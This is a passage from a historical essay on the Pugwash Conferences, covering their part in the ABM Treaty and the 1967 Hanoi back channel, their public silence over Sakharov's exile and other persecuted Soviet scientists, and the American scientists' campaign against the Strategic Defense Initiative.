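The idea originated outside Pugwash. Emanuel Adler, who compared Pugwash to a switchboard, traces the treaty to American experts who developed the theory at home, won over their own government and helped spread the idea to the Soviet Union. It was still new to most of the Soviet participants who heard it from these experts. Several of those participants had connections to Brezhnev, Kosygin or the officials responsible for arms control, but historians have found very little evidence of what they passed on. Rani thinks this lack of evidence should not count for much, given how secretive Soviet policymaking was. She is right, but the most important step in the account, that the participants passed the idea on to Soviet policymakers, is therefore an inference.

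Other explanations are simpler. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success to improve relations with Washington. American officials could explain the case for limits to them directly, as McNamara had. The two leaders may also have concluded that missile defences did not work, in which case they gave up very little by limiting them. They may have used the Americans' arguments in public because they believed them, or only because the arguments were useful in negotiations.

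Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. In one, all the leaders' technical advisers had become pessimistic about missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits whatever the scientists said about stability. In the other, some optimism remained, and the scientists' argument was crucial. On these odds, the chance that the scientists were decisive is at most about half, and somewhat lower if their argument never reached the leaders.

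One reader objected that this was hard to reconcile with her description of the treaty as a "big win" for Track II diplomacy. She told another reader that if the discussions had any effect, it was to make Soviet negotiators propose extensive limits and want an agreement. She thought that without Pugwash, Moscow might still have accepted an American proposal. The second reader also worried that she had chosen the case because it was a success. She answered that she wanted to know how much such talks can achieve at best. That is a fair reason for choosing it, but it is also a reason to expect less from an ordinary dialogue.

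The ABM Treaty is still the best example of Pugwash's influence on policy, and suspicion in Washington did little to obstruct that influence. The argument for limiting missile defenses was already respectable there, so Pugwash had to reach Soviet leaders rather than persuade the State Department. Those leaders had reason to listen to Millionshchikov and Artsimovich, whom Soviet authorities had trusted to travel abroad.

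Rani doubts that the treaty slowed the arms race much, because the Soviet stockpile went on growing quickly after 1972 and neither country was about to build an effective national defence. She thinks the treaty mainly helped by improving relations and making later negotiations easier.

### The study group and the campaigners

Unlike the conferences, which issued public statements, the SADS meetings were confidential. Rani concludes from Evangelista's evidence that contact outside the main conferences was crucial in changing Soviet minds about missile defence. Small groups could return to the same subject repeatedly and did not have to spend the last day arguing over the wording of a statement.

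Confidential meetings also gave officials less to complain about. In December 1964 Herbert Scoville, an assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Bernard Feld that one-sided statements had "detracted from the usefulness of the Pugwash conferences" because Moscow could use the statements as propaganda. Feld could not easily dismiss this complaint as anti-communism, because Scoville was not hostile to Pugwash. Feld's accounts, which Rubinson studied for Kraft and Sachse's book, record a $50 donation from Scoville in 1972.

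The smaller, confidential meetings between American and Soviet scientists depended on acquaintances made at the Pugwash conferences. Confidentiality did not end official suspicion, since the State Department had barred some of its own arms control advisers from bilateral contacts.

Public campaigning was also useful, at least in the United States. Many American scientists openly opposed their government's plans for missile defence, and in August 1969 their allies in the Senate came within a vote of blocking the plans. Nobody could have run such a campaign in Moscow. Ruth Adams told Spencer that Pugwash always worked through official negotiators. She contrasted this with the work of Randall Forsberg, who founded the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals and, in Adams's view, had "an enormous impact in the United States".

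Campaigning and quiet persuasion could support the same treaty, but it was harder for one organization to do both, because an official who disliked a Pugwash statement about Vietnam might hold it against a physicist who had come to talk about radar.

### An approach to Hanoi

In June 1967 Henry Kissinger attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris where participants discussed how to start talks between the United States and North Vietnam. Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist, offered to go to Hanoi and to take his friend Raymond Aubrac, a hero of the French Resistance. Aubrac knew the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, who had stayed at his house in 1946 and was godfather to his daughter.

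The two Frenchmen, Marcovich and Aubrac, reached Hanoi in July and met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. Pham told them that talks could begin only after the Americans stopped bombing North Vietnam. Kissinger passed this to Washington. In August the Johnson administration replied that it would stop the bombing if this led promptly to productive discussions, on the assumption that Hanoi would not take military advantage of the pause. But shortly before the two men were due to return with the message, American aircraft heavily bombed the area around Hanoi, and the North Vietnamese refused them visas. The two men instead passed messages through North Vietnam's representative in Paris until the exchange broke down in October.

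The route of this back channel is unusually clear. A plan made at a Pugwash meeting led two men to carry messages between governments. Johnson publicly repeated the American offer in a speech in San Antonio in September, but the effort did not produce negotiations.

The bombing made the offer look like an ultimatum, and a trustworthy messenger could not change that. Hanoi had good reason to believe that Aubrac was reporting Washington's words accurately, but just as much reason to doubt Washington. The two governments' interests probably explain the failure better still. Johnson wanted something in return for stopping the bombing, while Hanoi rejected any conditions and was preparing the Tet Offensive, which it launched in January 1968. Talks opened in Paris that May, after the offensive had shaken American confidence and Johnson had restricted the bombing. The same proposal from a more respected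 organisation would almost certainly have failed in 1967.

Johnson's attitude to Pugwash had little effect on any of this. He had refused to send greetings to its conference in Addis Ababa, even though Feld considered the subject, science in developing countries, minimally controversial. He once said that he would be "destroyed" if Senator Dodd accused him of being soft on communism. Yet his government was willing to use a channel that had come out of a Pugwash meeting, because a private message could help him and he could deny it if it failed. Pugwash's public opposition to the war doesn't seem to have damaged the channel either. Hanoi was unlikely to object to that opposition, and Washington was relying on Kissinger, whom it already employed as a consultant.

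### The dispute over Pugwash's influence

Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, described the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers". Kubbig (1998) also applied the image to the Vietnam War, but stressed the limits of the conferences as a forum for communication. The image suits the Hanoi episode, in which Pugwash opened a channel that the governments then failed to use. Kai-Henrik Barth, whose assessment Kraft and Sachse quote, went further and credited the conferences with generating new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially on the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The black boxes partly support this claim, but the ABM argument does not, because the Americans brought it to the conferences.

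The most striking sceptic was the physicist Richard Garwin, himself a participant, who wrote privately in October 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing". In the same letter he conceded that they had educated people, "some of whom are very important". Rotblat also thought that education was the main achievement. The two men largely agreed about what had happened at the meetings, but Garwin did not think it mattered much. But he was writing before the ABM negotiations, and might have judged the education more generously in 1972.

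Newspapers were not a reliable guide to the conferences' standing. In October 1964 the *New York Times* reported that policymakers in Washington and Moscow paid "serious attention" to Pugwash's results, but a month earlier the White House had refused to send a greeting.

By the 1970s Pugwash faced competition as well as distrust, because American and Soviet officials now met frequently. Feld recalled in 1981 that Pugwash had come to seem "less and less interesting, because there were a lot of channels for discussion". Rubinson, in Kraft and Sachse's book, thinks the American group would have found it harder to influence policy even without the accusations about communists and the CIA.

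Suspicion had a clearer effect on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which Pugwash might have helped to shape. McGeorge Bundy and two colleagues announced the plan in December 1966 for a centre where scientists from East and West would study problems common to advanced societies, and it opened in Austria in 1972. The historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, whom Evangelista quotes, found that the negotiators were "particularly careful not to associate with disarmament activists", above all Pugwash. Bundy disliked Pugwash, and the Soviet side wanted to concentrate on industry, health and the environment. But the leading Soviet negotiator, Dzhermen Gvishiani, was close to Pugwash and knew many of its American and Soviet participants. His wife Liudmila, Kosygin's daughter, attended several of its meetings.

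## Silence over Sakharov and other persecuted scientists

Pugwash also faced criticism from people who shared its fear of nuclear war. Its founders had urged scientists to act on their consciences, and by the 1970s the Soviet government was punishing scientists who did so. Moscow might stop sending delegates if Pugwash protested publicly, but if Pugwash stayed silent, outsiders could reasonably ask why it took a moral stand on nuclear weapons and not on the imprisonment of colleagues.

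### From the academicians' letter to Gorky

Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but from the late 1960s he campaigned for civil liberties. In 1970 the authorities put the biologist Zhores Medvedev in a psychiatric hospital for his writings. At an international symposium at a genetics institute, Sakharov wrote on the blackboard that he was collecting signatures in Medvedev's defence. According to Sakharov.space, two or three scientists signed during the break. Soviet and foreign scientists protested, and the hospital released Medvedev after less than three weeks.

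On 29 August 1973, *Pravda* published a letter in which 40 members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences accused Sakharov of serving hostile propaganda. Pyotr Kapitza did not sign, but the signatories included Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who had sat on the first Continuing Committee, and Moisey Markov, a physicist who attended Pugwash workshops in 1980.

A signature on such a letter is weak evidence of what the signatory believed. In October 1975, after Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize, the KGB sent the Party's Central Committee a secret note, which the Bukovsky Archive has published as *Discrediting Sakharov* (2016). The note proposed that Party departments and the Academy's leaders prepare an open letter from prominent scientists denouncing the award. The 1973 letter probably had a similar origin, and a scientist who refused to sign could lose permission to travel. But Western participants still had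 to decide how to treat men who had publicly denounced a colleague.

Yuri Orlov, another physicist, founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1976 to record Soviet violations of the human rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 governments had signed the year before. In 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. During part of the trial, officials locked his lawyer in a room next to the courtroom. Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist in the same group who wanted to emigrate to Israel, received 13 years on a charge of spying for the United States.

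Sakharov remained free until he protested against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 22 January 1980 the police stopped him on a Moscow street and took him to a prosecutor, who told him he had lost all his state honours. The same day, as he recalls in the American Institute of Physics' *Exile in Gorky 1980-1986*, a special flight took him and his wife, Elena Bonner, to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He had no trial. *Izvestiia* said the authorities had removed him "by administrative means", according to *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (2023), a translation from the underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*. A policeman guarded the door of his flat around the clock, and only close relatives and colleagues from his physics institute could visit.

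### What Pugwash published

On 19 and 20 January 1980, just before Sakharov's exile, Pugwash held a workshop in Geneva on nuclear forces in Europe. In that month's Pugwash newsletter, Director-General Martin Kaplan argued that the organization had a unique function in keeping communication open when official exchanges broke down. He urged scientists to remain cool and rational, and not to let the "hot emotionalism" of the public, the media and some politicians blur their vision. He was writing about the collapse of détente in general, not responding to Sakharov's case.

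A second workshop met in Geneva from 11 to 13 April, when Sakharov had been in Gorky for almost three months. Markov and Pavlichenko attended, as did Valentin Falin, a member of the Party's Central Committee. Participants spent several hours negotiating one paragraph about missiles. Neither the workshop's report nor Kaplan's editorial in Pugwash's newsletter for April 1980 mentions Sakharov. The newsletter did cover the war he had protested against, in a paper by an Egyptian participant comparing Soviet and Western ideas for neutralising Afghanistan. The same issue includes a birthday tribute to Dorothy Hodgkin, the British chemist who was president of Pugwash, in which Rotblat praised the few scientists with the courage to "speak out against iniquities and social injustice".

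The Pugwash Council protested publicly when it chose to. In August 1981 the Canadian government refused visas on security grounds to two people invited to the Pugwash conference in Banff. The Council debated the refusal at length, cabled its regrets to both people and issued a public protest at the opening. According to Pugwash's newsletter for October 1981, the Council would very likely have cancelled the conference if it had known earlier. The newsletter did not name the two people but noted that one had attended the first conference in 1957 and many since. That description fits Pavlichenko, whom historians link to the KGB.

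In its statement on the Banff conference, the Council called on governments to carry out the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act, but added in the same paragraph, "The right to survive is the overriding priority." It named no prisoner and no government that had broken those provisions, yet it named Israel when it deplored the bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Direct interference with a Pugwash meeting could explain why the Council responded to Canada's visa refusal and not to Sakharov's exile, but it does not explain why the Council was willing to criticise Israel.

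Soviet participation probably affected what the Council was willing to publish. After anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected a leak from a secret weapons laboratory. In a letter in the Meselson Archive, a Pugwash participant complained that the Council's public passage on the outbreak was "rather feeble" and reflected "much compromise". The working group's own text included slightly more about it. The participants also had to spend a long time persuading a Soviet colleague, Reutov, in a private session.

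Pugwash's public reticence in the spring of 1980 is reasonably well documented, but any private efforts on Sakharov's behalf are not. A quiet word with Markov might have left no record, so the lack of evidence does not prove that Pugwash did nothing. There is even less evidence of what it did after the academicians' letter or the trials of Orlov and Shcharansky.

### What Sakharov asked for

Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, describes both letters. In the second, he complained that Soviet delegates behaved as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", which made the conferences less useful for discussing security. He asked Pugwash to judge both superpowers by the same standards and defend persecuted scientists. He meant the letter for an anniversary meeting in Canada,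 but it never arrived there and reached the West only months later. The letter may be the underground text that the Open Society Archives catalogue as *Appeal addressed to scientists and participants of the Pugwash Conference* (1982).

The directives that Soviet delegates carried in the late 1950s support his description. But Sakharov had never seen his colleagues at a Pugwash meeting, and Spencer thinks this made him unfair to them. For example, Sakharov didn't seem to recognise Lev Artsimovich as a possible ally against missile defences, although Artsimovich had personally praised his writing. A delegate who followed his instructions in public might still argue for a better policy at home.

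From Gorky, Sakharov said that he was counting on people of integrity, including "scientific colleagues", to defend his rights actively, as *A Chronicle of Current Events* recorded. In *The Responsibility of Scientists*, Sakharov (1981) hoped that well-organised campaigns would ease the lot of prisoners and strengthen the international scientific community. He praised Orlov and others for their sacrifices but accepted that many colleagues in totalitarian countries, who faced far greater risks than Western scientists did, had not found the strength for such a struggle.

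Sakharov did not always ask for a boycott. JTA's *Sakharov Links 1980 Olympics to the Freeing of POCs* reports that before the Moscow Games he said he deeply respected the motives of people who wanted one, but also asked each visiting delegation to take responsibility for one or more named prisoners. Western Pugwashites could have done something similar by attending a conference and asking their Soviet colleagues about Orlov.

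### Scientists who protested

In September 1973, the US National Academy of Sciences threatened to stop cooperating in scientific exchanges because of the treatment of Sakharov. The threat "amazed observers", according to the FAS newsletter, which also reported that 150 scientists at the National Institutes of Health had made a similar threat on behalf of Jewish scientists who wanted to emigrate.

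After Sakharov's exile in 1980, the U.S. National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars with its Soviet counterpart but did not end the exchange of individual scientists. The American group Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky asked researchers to pledge to curtail their own cooperation with the Soviet Union. In March, the Federation of American Scientists urged American scientists in *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980) to consider announcing, as individuals, that they would refuse exchanges until Sakharov regained his political rights.

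Other scientists protested and kept talking. In February 1980 delegations from East and West met in Hamburg for a scientific forum under the Helsinki agreement. Valentin Turchin, an émigré Soviet scientist, had exchanged letters with Philip Handler, the Academy's president, about boycotting it. In London a member of Parliament wanted the British delegation to propose adjourning until Moscow released Orlov (Hansard, 1980). The forum went ahead, and delegates sent Leonid Brezhnev a telegram urging Sakharov's return. The Helsinki Commission (1980), an American body that monitored the agreement, reprinted the telegram with its hearings. The American delegate raised the case again in his closing address. The final statement did not mention Sakharov but included a passage on human rights.

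Handler did not want to cut off Soviet scientists altogether. That December, Handler (1980) told delegates at a Madrid conference reviewing the Helsinki agreement that science was "essentially pointless" without communication (*Statement by Philip Handler*). He treated exchanges as valuable to both sides, so a threat to suspend some of them could put pressure on Moscow.

### The argument for reticence

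The case for keeping quiet has three premises:

1. The Pugwash channel made nuclear war less likely.
2. A public protest would have closed it.
3. A protest would not have helped the victims.

The first premise is plausible but hard to measure. Pugwash's best claim to have reduced the danger was its part in the ABM Treaty of 1972, and by 1980 governments had many other ways to talk. Kaplan could fairly reply that official talks were then breaking down and unofficial ones mattered more. The April workshop agreed that neither side should change the balance of nuclear forces in Europe during negotiations, but the Soviet Union went on deploying new missiles, and NATO began deploying its own in 1983. Even a small reduction in the chance of a nuclear war would be worth a great deal, so the first premise doesn't have to be very strong, and the argument depends much more on the second.

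The American Academy's experience is evidence against the second premise. It threatened Moscow in 1973 and suspended seminars in 1980, yet the Soviet Academy still created a counterpart to the American Academy's new arms control committee. The two committees met twice a year, according to Gottstein's *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*. Soviet delegates also went to Hamburg, though they could expect to hear about Sakharov there, and accepted a final statement.

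Pugwash was in a weaker position than the Academy. Moscow wanted access to American laboratories, which the Academy could help provide and Pugwash could not. The Academy could also protest without any Soviet scientist's agreement, whereas Soviet scientists sat on the Pugwash Council. Markov could hardly have endorsed a statement defending a man he had signed a letter against, and if his colleagues had outvoted him, his government might have ordered him to leave. Individual Soviet participants were also at risk. In Spencer's interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat said that outspoken Soviet scientists sometimes stopped coming, and that he presumed their outspokenness was the reason.

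This is a good argument against a statement by the whole Council, but a poor one against protests by individuals or by national groups in the West. Pugwash's rule was that participants attended as individuals, so an American who signed a petition for Orlov spoke only for himself. If Moscow had punished Pugwash for it, Pugwash could have cited that rule.

The third premise is partly true. Sakharov remained in exile in Gorky for almost seven years despite protests. Shcharansky and Orlov left the Soviet Union in 1986 under agreements between Washington and Moscow, and Mikhail Gorbachev let Sakharov return that December while seeking better relations with the West. Governments made these decisions for their own reasons, but the campaigns had by then made all three men famous, and Gorbachev had more to gain by freeing a prisoner whom Western scientists cared about. Medvedev's quick release in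 1970 is a clearer success for protest. Fame may also have protected Sakharov from worse treatment, since the government exiled him rather than putting him on trial.

Private appeals had a mixed record too. Kapitza had helped free the physicist Lev Landau from prison under Stalin by writing to the leadership. In 1980 he wrote to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, on behalf of Sakharov and Orlov, but neither man went free as a result. Other dissidents wanted Kapitza to speak publicly, but he believed in approaching the powerful alone. His example shows that a colleague who said nothing in public might still be trying to help, but it doesn't show that private appeals worked better.

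A later story suggests that speaking up at a meeting could help without ending the meeting. Spencer told Rotblat that Vitalii Goldansky, a Soviet chemist, had begun working for Sakharov's return after the Canadian physicist Eric Fawcett appealed for it at a forum in Moscow. The story is second-hand, and its date is doubtful. Rotblat thought Fawcett had attended the second of two forums. If that was the February 1987 forum, Sakharov was already home.

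### Neutral about what?

As a go-between, Pugwash had good reason to be neutral about policy. In a paper for the April 1980 workshop, Rotblat and the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero argued that neither side should abandon arms control over unrelated events, since doing so would imply that only the other side benefited from it. By the same reasoning, Pugwash should have kept discussing missiles whatever happened to Sakharov.

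Pugwash could have stayed neutral on questions where the two governments had opposing interests, such as whether NATO should deploy a missile, and still objected to Sakharov's exile. A physicist's freedom to discuss Afghanistan affected the conferences directly, because they depended on scientists telling each other what they thought. After January 1980, every Soviet delegate knew what could happen to a famous colleague who spoke his mind in public.

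The Soviet government did not accept the distinction, because it regarded the treatment of its citizens as an internal matter. Sakharov's opinions also made the distinction harder to maintain. In August 1980, days before Pugwash met at Breukelen in the Netherlands, he asked Western governments to be more "decisive and uncompromising" with Moscow, as The Press reported in *Sakharov call* (1980). Soviet officials could easily have presented any defence of him as support for a tougher Western policy. Pugwash would have had to explain that it was defending his right to speak, not his opinions, and some people would not have believed it.

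### What the silence cost

Two groups had reason to think less of Pugwash, though it is harder to show that they did. The American scientists who gave up exchanges for Sakharov's sake had a clear reason, since Pugwash was asking them to trust a body that included some of his accusers. Western officials who already suspected Pugwash of favouring Moscow could now contrast its protest to Canada with how little it said about Sakharov's exile in Gorky. Neither group is known to have withdrawn money or stayed away for this reason.

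Pugwash still received attention. Its January 1981 newsletter reported wide press coverage of the Breukelen conference, especially of a statement on the medical consequences of nuclear war. In August 1982 Pugwash held its anniversary conference in Warsaw, while Poland was under martial law, and 97 Nobel laureates joined it in a declaration on the danger of nuclear war. The Polish government sent the text to other governments as a Committee on Disarmament document, *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982). The laureates' support suggests that many distinguished scientists still thought well of Pugwash's cause. But the Polish government, which had imprisoned its opponents, could also use the declaration to present itself as a friend of peace.

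The Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987) described the organisation as "alive and well, notwithstanding reports to the contrary", and listed changing times, shifting constituencies and a shortage of money among its difficulties. These problems could explain much of any decline, even without the silence over Sakharov.

The firmest evidence of lost credibility comes from Sakharov himself, who wrote to Pugwash that its Soviet delegates were not independent and that it should defend persecuted colleagues. Ruth Adams guessed that he considered it "a compromise group", but told Spencer she had never asked him. Sakharov had not given up on Pugwash entirely, since he wrote to it twice and apparently attended one of its meetings late in life.

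## Opposition to the Strategic Defense Initiative and standing with the Reagan administration

While Sakharov was still in exile, many American scientists were arguing publicly with their own government. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked the country's scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to intercept Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Several of its leading opponents had attended Pugwash conferences. Supporters of SDI accused its opponents of presenting partisan judgements as science.

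### The technical objections

Planners imagined several layers of defence, each attacking at a different point in a missile's flight. Robert Jastrow, a physicist who had founded a NASA research institute, explained in *Commentary* magazine in December 1984 why this appealed to him. If three layers each stopped 80 per cent of what reached them, only 0.8 per cent would get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 80 warheads out of 10,000. His article and the letters that followed are in a White House aide's file, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025).

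Jastrow's sum works only if the later layers perform just as well when the first one fails. Six critics, including the physicists Hans Bethe, Richard Garwin and Victor Weisskopf, replied in March 1985 that the first layer would fail and the others would then be swamped. They made the first three of these objections, and computer specialists pressed the fourth:

- The best time to attack a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are burning and it has not yet released its warheads. A weapon launched from the ground on warning would have to climb at least 650 miles in those few minutes, and the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned faster.
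- After the boost phase, a missile could release its warheads among a swarm of cheap decoys.
- Weapons already in orbit would avoid the delay but would be easy to attack. Edward Teller, one of SDI's best-known supporters, agreed that an enemy could destroy lasers in space beforehand.
- Computers would have to track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them within minutes, and nobody could test the software realistically before a nuclear war. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel over this in 1985.

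If the first layer stopped only 20 per cent of the missiles, and the other two each stopped only half of what reached them, 2,000 of the 10,000 warheads would get through.

Supporters answered that research might solve these problems. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival*, a government study team had found in 1983 that a space-based defence was feasible even against sophisticated countermeasures. But the team's deputy chairman, Major General John Toomay, said its members tended to be pessimistic about reaching the technical goals but thought the research was worth doing. By his account, the government's experts and its critics disagreed less about the physics than about whether to pursue research that might fail.

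### The satellite error

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaigning group in Massachusetts, published its study of SDI in March 1984. The group supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* described its verdict as "unsurprising". The UCS panel assumed perfect aiming and faultless software, but its members still concluded in The New York Review of Books that laser satellites would have to number "in the thousands". They calculated that the defence would need 2,400.

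The panel's estimate of the number of satellites needed was much too high. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one place only briefly, so a defender needs a large fleet to have a few satellites within range when an attack begins. The panel had assumed that all the Soviet missiles stood in one place, but they were spread along a 5,000-mile arc, so more of the satellites would be within range of some of them. In April Garwin testified for the UCS in the Senate, and the estimate fell to 800. The panel then allowed for the fact that a satellite can destroy a nearby missile faster than a distant one, and reduced the figure to 300. Jastrow preferred a weapons laboratory's figure of 90.

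The panel had also estimated that a particle-beam weapon would weigh 40,000 tons, while Jastrow said 25. The panel's members admitted the mistake but replied that 25 tons covered only the accelerator, not the much heavier magnets.

Supporters of SDI made good use of the critics' errors. At Jastrow's price of a billion dollars a satellite, lowering the estimate from 2,400 satellites to 90 cut the cost from $2.4 trillion to $90 billion. In *The Politics of Some Scientists*, the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly described a Pentagon wall chart that showed the critics' estimates falling.

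Jastrow argued, without accusing the panel of lying, that theorists check a surprising result more carefully than a welcome one, and that the panel had accepted an absurd number because its members already thought SDI was dangerous. His account of how partisanship can spoil honest work is believable, but two admitted errors are weak evidence of a pattern. If each error were equally likely to favour SDI or count against it, both would count against it a quarter of the time. Jastrow also claimed to have found errors in a study the physicist Ashton Carter wrote for Congress. Carter replied that Jastrow had misread it, and that three senior reviewers had already found no substance in the same complaints.

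The UCS said the number of satellites hardly affected its case, and used Jastrow's preferred calculation to show why. In that calculation, 120 laser satellites could destroy 1,400 missiles based in one place if they had 150 seconds. If Moscow added 3,000 small, fast-burning missiles in one area, leaving the lasers only 40 seconds, the defence would need 120 × (3,000/1,400) × (150/40), or about 960, more satellites. The United States would have to spend nearly $1 trillion to counter missiles that cost about $50 billion.

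This was a good reply, although the authors had chosen the Soviet deployment that best suited their argument. But the panel had published its first figure to influence a public debate and could not easily withdraw it. Months after Garwin's testimony, a magazine of the American Association for the Advancement of Science was still reporting that SDI needed 2,400 laser stations.

### Advertisements and a boycott

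In May 1985 the UCS began a $90,000 publicity campaign with a television commercial and a full-page newspaper advertisement. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported that the advertisement called SDI technologically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and "morally repugnant". About 1,000 scientists had joined the opposition, including 54 Nobel laureates. They asked both Washington and Moscow to give up space defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985).

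Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, refused to sign because he thought the statement "more polemic than science". He said it would be dishonest to use his credentials to take a position on research he hadn't studied. His objection does not apply to Garwin, who had spent many years working on missile defence and ways to defeat it, but it probably does apply to a chemist or an astronomer who signed.

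Scientists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started a separate pledge not to seek or accept SDI funds. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them a majority of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Harvard, a third of the physicists had signed. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty members and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 mathematicians signed, according to Papers Past's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*. By May 1986 more than 6,500 scientists had signed nationally, about two-fifths of them graduate students or junior researchers.

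The figures for whole departments are the most useful because they show how many people did not sign, but they are an imperfect measure of opinion. Signatories knew that their colleagues might see their names, and campuses with energetic organisers may not have been typical. Some people also gave up nothing by signing. A teaching case in the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* concerns a graduate student who would never have applied for SDI money anyway. Meanwhile, about 3,000 academic researchers had inquired about SDI funding by 1985.

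The pledge was advocacy, and its text, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, called the programme "deeply misguided and dangerous". Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, said he wanted the public to know that scientists did not think the programme would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that few people on either side expected a boycott to cripple it, but critics hoped a boycott would slow funding in Congress.

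SDI officials also wanted to benefit from scientists' reputations. James Ionson, who ran the programme's university research, told academics that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to fund the programme generously. Paul Gray, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to this use of his university's name.

In *Redefining Science* (2016), Rubinson argues that the American government had come to treat science as purely technical and to dismiss moral objections to nuclear weapons as emotional. Many scientists responded by making only technical arguments. The boycott's organisers also made political arguments, and the historian Rebecca Slayton, in *Discursive Choices* (2007), examines how they moved between these and scientific ones.

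### The Physical Society's assessment

The American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional association, wanted an assessment of Reagan's proposal because its members disagreed sharply about it. Seventeen physicists worked for 18 months on the *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, which dealt with directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. They released the 424-page report on 23 April 1987.

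The Physical Society's panel concluded that the technology would have to improve by factors ranging from 100 to more than a million, according to The Scientist's *APS*. It held that nobody yet knew enough to decide whether such weapons could work, and that an informed decision would require "a decade or more of intensive research". This was more cautious than the verdict of the UCS, which had told newspaper readers that only a "coincidence of miracles" could make the system work.

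Supporters of the initiative still called the report political. Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos told a House Republican committee that it contained technical errors. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, criticised a separate statement by the Society's governing council against early deployment. He said the statement abandoned "all pretense of being based on scientific factors", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*.

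Seitz's complaint about the council was fairer than the attack on the panel. By 1987 SDI's managers were planning a first defence that would use projectiles instead of beams, as the chairman of the report's review committee acknowledged in Physics Today's *Postscript*. The panel had not studied projectiles, so its findings could not settle whether the government should deploy them. The council used the occasion of the panel's assessment to recommend a policy.

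The report still gave physicists something close to a common position. In *Speaking as scientists* (2003), Slayton finds that physicists reached some agreement by arguing from natural laws, whereas computer specialists remained divided between theory and practice and never gained the same authority. The objection that the software could not be tested was among the most serious, but it came from the less influential profession.

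### What Pugwash said

Pugwash held a symposium on strategic defences in London in December 1985, and John Holdren and Rotblat published the papers in *Strategic defences and the future of the arms race* (1987). Pugwash did not organise the UCS study, the pledge or the Physical Society's report, but the same people often took part in several of these activities. Weisskopf, for instance, signed the letter to *Commentary* and wrote for the Pugwash newsletter.

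In June 1987 a Pugwash workshop in Geneva discussed SDI and the 1972 ABM Treaty. In a newsletter editorial, Martin Kaplan wrote that the participants had agreed on strict observance of the treaty, which in their view ruled out everything in SDI except restricted research. The following month, 12 people, including Rotblat, Dorothy Hodgkin and Bernard Feld, marked Pugwash's thirtieth anniversary with a statement in Nova Scotia. They listed support for the scientists' movements against SDI among Pugwash's efforts, and condemned SDI for its "technical unfeasibility and malign effect on arms control".

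No Soviet scientist signed this statement, but it placed Pugwash on one side of an American political dispute. The anniversary group also went further than the evidence when it declared SDI unfeasible. Less than three months earlier, the Physical Society's panel had concluded that nobody could yet judge whether beam weapons would work.

The newsletter also announced that Hodgkin had received the Lenin Peace Prize, partly as president of Pugwash. Pugwash said the money from this and two other awards would go to its foundation in Geneva. Nothing suggests that the prize affected anyone's views on missile defense. But the scientists who broke with Cyrus Eaton in 1960 had worried about far less direct links with Moscow, and anyone who wanted to call Pugwash pro-Soviet could now point to the Soviet prize money.

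### "Moscow's line"

In 1983 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, became head of the new Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat. Its members studied SDI and raised many of the American critics' objections, arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat it at a fraction of its cost. Official Soviet media also campaigned against the programme. In August 1985, for example, Moscow radio warned Turkish listeners that Washington wanted to drag their country into SDI, in a broadcast translated by JPRS (1985), an American government service.

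Some people in the West concluded that the American critics were repeating Moscow's line. Kraft and colleagues cite writers who presented scientists campaigning for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Schlafly criticized Bethe for having attended "Cyrus Eaton's Pugwash Conferences" in the 1960s, although the conferences were no longer Eaton's by then. In *The Pugwash Connection*, she had earlier accused Pugwash itself of setting a "propaganda line" at its 1980 conference in the Netherlands.

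A claim about how long a missile burns is true or false whoever makes it, though a reader who can't check it may still want to know who is making it. Velikhov's government would have opposed SDI whether or not it could work, so his agreement with the criticisms gave Americans little reason to believe them and no reason to disbelieve them. UCS had also published enough for other people to check. Jastrow tested its satellite count with a map, a pin and a sheet of celluloid, a method that didn't depend on Velikhov's opinion, and found that the count was wrong.

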